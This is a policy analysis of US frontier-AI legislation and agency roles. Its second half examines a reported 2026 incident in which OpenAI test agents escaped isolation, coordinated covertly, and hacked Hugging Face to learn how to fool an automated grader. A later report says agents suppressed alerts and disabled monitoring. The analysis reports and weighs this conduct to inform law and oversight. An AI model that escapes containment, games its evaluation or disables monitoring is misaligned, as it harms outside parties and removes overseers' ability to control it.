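The sponsors have changed their minds about which office should do the technical work. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which gave the job to CAISI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the center would have received accident reports and licensed the IVOs. The draft would also have established the center in statute. At that stage, the rules for large developers applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

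The FRONTIER Act updated that draft's Commerce Department provisions, according to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*, which collects endorsements of the bill. The bill gave CAISI's duties to the new Under Secretary and did not mention the center.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the list of definitions creates the post of Under Secretary. The July bill gives the Under Secretary's office no budget and no special power to hire experts. June's draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, about what Obernolte has said CAISI needs, and would have let the center pay technical staff more than the usual civil service rates. The July bill lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, not the cost of reading incident reports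 or supervising IVOs.

According to the essay, a new office would also be unlikely to meet the 180-day deadline, because the secretary would have to choose an Under Secretary, who would then have to recruit staff and write several complicated sets of rules. CAISI would have a head start, but the essay's expectations for it are also low, partly because Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had recently left.

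Congress could fix the lack of money fairly easily. Lawmakers often create an office in one bill and fund it in another, and even an authorization of $100 million provides no money until Congress passes a separate spending bill. Special hiring powers are harder to add later because they require a change in the law.

Trahan's November revision partly addresses the criticism. It would create an Office of AI Security whose head would need Senate confirmation, though the president could still dismiss that person. Under the July version, the commerce secretary alone would have chosen the Under Secretary, although the president nominates and the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. Trahan released a summary of the revised bill on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

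Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. The amended version would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and place it under the official responsible for standards.

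If Congress passed both bills, the Commerce Department would have one office that tests models and another that regulates developers. The testers might find it easier to give an honest opinion if they did not also have to defend the department's rules. But the regulator would need their help to judge an IVO's work, and the July bill gives the Under Secretary no authority to require it.

### Other proposals for stopping a model

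Other lawmakers, and one AI company, would divide the work differently.

| Proposal | Who checks or decides | How the government enforces it | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Department and the IVOs it licenses | Attorney general and participating states sue | Commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Outside reviewers, under government oversight | Civil penalties | The government, in a serious and immediate danger |
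| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Shutdown orders | Homeland Security, if a system could cause "catastrophic harm" |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who need no license | Through a court | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |

The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks much like those in the FRONTIER Act, but does not name the agency that would run the system. The clearest difference between the two is that states could add stricter rules under the SAFE AI Act, since Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling".

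The AI Kill Switch Act deals only with emergencies. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that its sponsors cited an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill's trigger is broader than the FRONTIER Act's because it depends on what a system can do. A model that could attack a power grid might qualify even if its developer kept it under tight control. This would let the Department of Homeland Security act early, but the bill might also cover many useful models whose safeguards work well.

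Homeland Security knows a good deal about power grids and water systems through CISA, but it has no program of its own for testing frontier models, so it would need CAISI or the NSA to tell it which models were dangerous. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, it would have to reconcile them. Otherwise, the exclusivity clause could prevent Homeland Security from using its new power in the cases that mattered most.

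Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could suspend a model only after the government proved in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Anthropic had an understandable reason to want judges to decide, because it had lost two models over a letter that contained no technical evidence. A president would also find it harder to influence a judge than a commerce secretary.

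But a judge would have to decide quickly on technical and perhaps classified evidence, while the model might still be in use. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay need not be long. The larger problem is the burden of proof. If the government could not prove that a disaster was close, a developer could keep running a model that even its own staff considered too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act on a preliminary judgment and test the evidence afterwards. That suits a fast-moving danger better, although the developer would bear the losses if the judgment was wrong.

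Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would add mandatory requirements to a system that is now mostly voluntary. Mills reports that lawmakers introduced it on September 18, about three months after the president's June order ruled out compulsory licensing.

### Objections from industry and safety groups

Technology companies generally want one national set of rules. TechNet, an association of technology executives, responded to the FRONTIER Act by saying that America needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. It called June's broader draft "a constructive starting point".

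Companies have the most to gain from the preemption of state law in such a bill, but preemption has also drawn the most varied opposition. June's draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reports. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

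The July bill is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the clause is meant to displace. The clause has no end date, whereas June's was limited to three years.

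Preemption also seems to take effect before anything replaces the state laws. The bill sets no later date for it, so states would apparently have to stop enforcing their rules as soon as the bill became law. Developers would not need a federal framework for another year, and the first IVO assessments might come later still. If the Under Secretary's office failed to get money or staff, states could not regulate in its place. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal rules were in force.

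Safety groups also object to letting companies write their own standards. On September 16, ARI (2026) and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked that any AI law let the government set binding safety standards, require independent evaluations of models, and allow states to go further. They cited accounts from several whistleblowers and incidents in which AI agents had escaped control.

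The FRONTIER Act meets these demands only in part. It would require independent assessments of the biggest developers, and the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. But each company would still decide how much risk to accept, subject to review by an assessor it hired. The bill clearly doesn't meet the groups' demand on state law, which the SAFE AI Act outline does meet.

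Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, hoped to add rules on keeping models inside their test environments, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July version of the bill would require developers to report a loss of control, but it has no specific rule on how securely they must isolate a model during testing.

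### Which committee is in charge

Congress has moved slowly partly because its committees disagree about which of them should handle AI. Faisal reported in late November that these disputes were holding up bipartisan bills. The disagreement resembles the one over the lead agency, because each committee oversees particular agencies. If the Commerce Department regulates AI, the Senate Commerce Committee will question its officials and write the next law. If Homeland Security gets the power to shut models down, the committee that oversees that department has a strong claim to handle AI. The Judiciary Committee is responsible for antitrust and criminal law, and the Banking Committee handles export controls.

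A bill that divides the work between agencies gives several committees a reason to want it. The House can send a bill to more than one committee, and it sent the FRONTIER Act to both Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan. In the Senate, a bill normally goes to the committee responsible for its main subject, so sponsors have a reason to write it to suit a friendly chair. A senator who wanted the Judiciary Committee to handle a bill might emphasize lawsuits and penalties, while one on the Commerce Committee might emphasize standards and testing. The choice of agency could then depend on the sponsor's committee rather than on which agency can do the work.

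The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to send each emergency order, after it is issued, to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Judiciary Committees of both chambers. All four committees could then catch mistakes, but this arrangement does not settle which Senate committee should write the law.

In September, ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders, asking them to advance the dozens of bipartisan AI bills that committees had already approved (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). All the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act except Maloy signed the letter, which suggests that the two groups may be able to combine their plans.

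| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June; the FRONTIER Act replaced its Commerce Department parts |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved by the House Science Committee in June; no floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced on July 23; revised summary released on November 19; no floor vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced; no floor vote |
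| American AI Security Act | Introduced on September 18; no floor vote |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; the company promised to rewrite its language on state laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft released on December 2; not yet introduced |

Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the SAFE AI Act's draft text, which gives the bill's sponsors a full proposal to negotiate over. They have little time to pass it in this Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, it will lapse and they will have to reintroduce it.

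Democrats will then choose the committee chairs in both chambers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight of AI companies and advises them to prepare for inquiries early in the year. A committee chair can call hearings, but creating a new regulator requires the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The White House advised Congress in March not to create one.

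## One incident tested against each agency's powers

On July 21, 2026, two days before the FRONTIER Act went to House committees, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it. The break-in is a hard case for every candidate for lead agency because it did real but modest damage, no customer took part, and it began during a test of a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

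### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The company had weakened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

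About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. The three think the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, so that they could fool it. The attack gained the agents nothing, since most already had the right answers and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them.

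Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigation found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research network. The legal questions depend heavily on what people at OpenAI knew at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
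| July 5 | Security staff respond to an outage that agents had caused, but the leaders of the response do not know about the message board |
| July 8 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 10 to 12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it |
| July 19 and 20 | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, and then to their link with Hugging Face |
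| July 21 | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |

Most of the evidence about what managers knew comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra's team spent six days at the company and read more than a thousand records of the agents' work. But their inquiry did not cover the earlier escapes or the company's response, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report.

### Whether prosecutors could charge anyone

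*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the break-in, they would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". One agent's reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that and carried on, prosecutors would have had strong evidence of intent, but courts have no established rule for treating software's reasoning as a company's state of mind.

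The hacking statute requires intentional access, and Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI says nobody at the company knew about the attack until a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. Marcus Hutchins, the security expert who pleaded guilty in the Kronos case, made the same point about knowledge in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

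Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagrees. He thinks the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this, but no company could say so after a second, third or fourth incident.

Kajunju's argument is stronger for future cases than for this one. In late May an OpenAI team knew that agents were reaching the internet, but that is far from knowing that they would attack another company. Even knowing that they might attack somebody is closer to recklessness than to intent. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if a developer reran the same test with the same model and the same weak barriers, because another break-in would be close to certain. OpenAI has found more attacks by its agents since July, but some may have happened earlier, so their dates would matter a great deal.

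In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison fits a civil lawsuit, where the owner of a dangerous animal often has to pay for the injuries it causes, but it doesn't establish the intent that the hacking statute requires.

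By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The department's December guidance rules out criminal liability for an AI system's unplanned behavior alone, which makes a charge over the July attack even less likely.

### What the FTC could do

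The FTC has been more active. On September 30 a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS and ABC, adds that the investigation began in the summer and concerns unfair or deceptive acts. The commission also planned to request information from METR. The FTC did not say which conduct it was examining, but Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) connects the inquiry with AI security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed.

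An unfairness case would be easier here than against a dangerous model that nobody has used. The injury has already happened, so the FTC would not have to predict one, and Hugging Face's customers could hardly have protected themselves from another company's experiment. OpenAI would answer that such tests show which safeguards a model needs before release. The commission could accept that and object only that the test was poorly isolated. The judge would then have to weigh the harm against the cost of better barriers, which is probably small compared with the cost of training the model.

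The FTC would have more trouble showing that the injury was substantial. Access to five datasets may be minor or serious, depending on what they contained. The FTC could also argue that further injury was likely, and it would have better evidence than it had against the laboratory LabMD, because OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

A deception case would rest on the company's promises. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. Even if that was untrue, the FTC would have to show that the assurance mattered to customers. A student who pays for ChatGPT has probably never thought about how OpenAI tests unreleased models, but a hospital choosing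 a supplier might. The people whose data the agents reached may not have been OpenAI's customers.

If the FTC won or settled, an order could be useful because OpenAI has already promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The commission could turn those promises into specific duties, which would avoid the vagueness that led a court to vacate its order against LabMD. But it probably couldn't fine OpenAI for a first violation, and the order would bind only OpenAI, although Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents.

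### Why antitrust law has little to say

The break-in harmed another technology company, but antitrust law seems a poor fit. A monopolist that sabotages a rival can violate the Sherman Act, but the agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no evidence that OpenAI gained customers or that Hugging Face lost any. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, included antitrust among the state laws his office was monitoring AI companies' compliance with, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He later sued under other laws.

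Nor has anyone alleged that developers agreed with one another to skip a safeguard.

### What officials could have required beforehand

CAISI and the NSA could not have required anything, because both depend on developers' consent. Even a developer that cooperated fully with President Trump's June order would have had no reason to submit the model behind most of the attack, since that model was for internal use.

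The timing shows how little a review of releases can cover. Officials had been deciding who could buy GPT-5.6 while the danger was developing inside OpenAI. The White House lifted its limits on the model on July 7, OpenAI resumed the tests on July 8, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal model began their attack on July 10.

An NSA test of the internal model would probably have shown that it was very good at hacking. OpenAI already knew that, which is why it was running its own test. The company lacked a secure place to run that test and staff who understood the early warnings. A visiting inspector might have noticed both problems, but no federal agency had the authority to send one. An export letter could have restricted foreigners' access to the model, perhaps including some of OpenAI's own staff, but it would not have made the test environment safer.

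Investigating such an incident takes legal power and technical skill. The Decoder reports that METR says outside researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. No federal agency now has both the power to demand this access and the staff to use it.

### If the FRONTIER Act had been law

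OpenAI is large enough for the bill's top tier, so a licensed private assessor would have judged its safeguards, including those for internal models. An assessor that read the late May findings might have told OpenAI to fix its test environment before resuming. This assumes the internal model was above the bill's computing threshold.

The July break-in would probably have counted as a critical safety incident, because the bill's reporting duty covers a loss of control. Hundreds of agents reached the internet and worked together for days while the company believed it had isolated them. OpenAI's lawyers might reply that exposing five datasets falls far short of what the bill means by a catastrophe. But on that reading, developers would not have to report near misses.

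The 72-hour deadline would have made almost no difference after the attack. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on July 20, so it would have had until July 23 to report, and it told the public on July 21. The reporting duty could have made a large difference earlier. If the first unauthorized use of the internet, on May 26, had counted as a loss of control, and OpenAI had recognized it within a day or two, the Commerce Department would have had a report by the end of May, about six weeks before the attack.

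Requiring a report of every small escape might overwhelm the new office, since a developer running tens of thousands of agents at a time might have something to report every week. Congress could instead require a short notice of each escape and a full report only when agents reached another company's systems or hid what they were doing.

The commerce secretary's emergency power would not have stopped the attack either, because it was over before OpenAI knew about it. The secretary could have suspended further tests if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI took a similar step by locking away the model and delaying other training, but it was free to decide when to resume.

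### The states act first

On August 4, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the break-in, including any notes that an agent had left for later versions of itself, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). They also asked the company to stop its internal cybersecurity tests immediately. That request was understandable, but following it for long would have been risky, because a developer that never tests a model's hacking ability won't know which safeguards the model needs.

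*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that the company had "released" an experimental model. OpenAI says the model escaped its restrictions during an internal test. The difference would matter under any law that applied only once a model was released.

Later in August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had violated the state's consumer protection law. He accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report.

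Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and gave OpenAI until October 1 to hand over internal messages and explain its leaders' decisions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley accused the company of giving the independent investigators too little information. The investigators, however, wrote that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had twice invited them back to examine more data. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their decisions about the report.

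California went furthest. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and, on November 16, sued both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The suit relies on two broad state laws. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, much as Section 5 does. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which Xinhua describes as interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

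The nuisance claim is the more original of the two. California argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended an attack or that a customer relied on the company's promises. A court can order OpenAI to remove such a danger before it injures more people. This comes closer to addressing model-level risk than any federal statute the Justice Department or the FTC enforces.

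Courts have differed over how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the doctrine to a drugmaker's marketing of opioids. OpenAI could argue that the attack harmed a few companies rather than the public, and that it has since repaired its test environment. California could reply by citing the more than 80 losses of control. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026).

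California is seeking court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the business practices law. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty for two defendants would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted a separate violation for each person OpenAI had misled. The court orders probably matter more than the money because they could dictate how the company tests its models.

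OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about.

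Other companies have had the same problem, which is a weak defense but a good argument for rules that apply to all of them. A judge in San Francisco can decide how OpenAI must test its models, but its competitors can carry on as before unless somebody sues them too. California also had unusual influence over OpenAI. When the company restructured, Bonta obtained binding commitments that require an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, Shopifreaks reports. The commitments did not prevent the break-in, but they are another promise the state can enforce.

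### How typical the case is

OpenAI's openness about this incident is weak evidence of how well voluntary disclosure works elsewhere, and lawmakers could easily read too much into it. The public knows a great deal about the attack because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI published its findings. A developer whose agents entered a small company's network unnoticed might have kept quiet.

The Hugging Face incident also had no human attacker. At the Senate hearing where Ohm spoke, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described attackers whom an AI model had guided into a water utility's control network, where they made more than 2,800 login attempts, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Prosecutors could charge those attackers under the existing hacking statute if they caught them. The Hugging Face case therefore shows a gap in criminal law for accidents, not a general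 failure to cover crimes that people commit with AI.

A hacking incident also cannot show which agency should judge whether a model could help someone make a biological virus, where the NSA's expertise would matter much less. The legal assessments could change too, because no court has yet ruled on California's theory and the FTC has not announced the result of its investigation.

### Extending the hacking statute

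Around the beginning of October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a bill to close the gap in criminal law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to 葉, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in two main ways. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

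In July, OpenAI was both the operator and the developer. The rule for operators might not have applied, because it still requires knowledge. The rule for developers fits much better. OpenAI plainly knew that its agents could hack, so the case would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. But the bill could not make the July attack a crime, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was legal at the time.

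"Should have known" is a low standard for a federal crime. Nearly every frontier developer now knows that its agents can hack, so in practice a conviction would depend on what counts as "reasonable". Murphy wants executives to face the possibility of prison, but a jury would have no settled standard for judging an AI test environment, and a careful engineer might refuse to run useful tests. Congress could reduce this problem by keeping the low standard for civil suits and requiring recklessness for a criminal conviction.

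Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. The bill also faces political resistance. Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

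### Rules on containment

Other proposals are meant to keep agents inside their test environments. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who wants containment language in the FRONTIER Act, pushed in August for a committee to work through the bill in September, Kelley reports. A binding rule could require a developer to have outsiders attack its test environment before running a model with hacking skills in it. Such a rule would have addressed the July failure more directly than the bill's existing duties on planning and reporting.

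Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a milder bill. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST publish standards and guidance on securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Guidance alone would not bind developers, but it would help a jury decide what precautions were reasonable under Hawley and Murphy's bill, and the FTC could use it to write a specific order.

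The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Violations could cost up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A switch would have been little use during the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI knew that anything needed to be shut down. When an alert reached the security team on July 19, the company began stopping the tests, although no such law required it to.

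Better barriers may not be enough either. Researchers told Axios that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. A containment rule would therefore need to cover monitoring as well as barriers, and require developers to keep records that their agents cannot alter.
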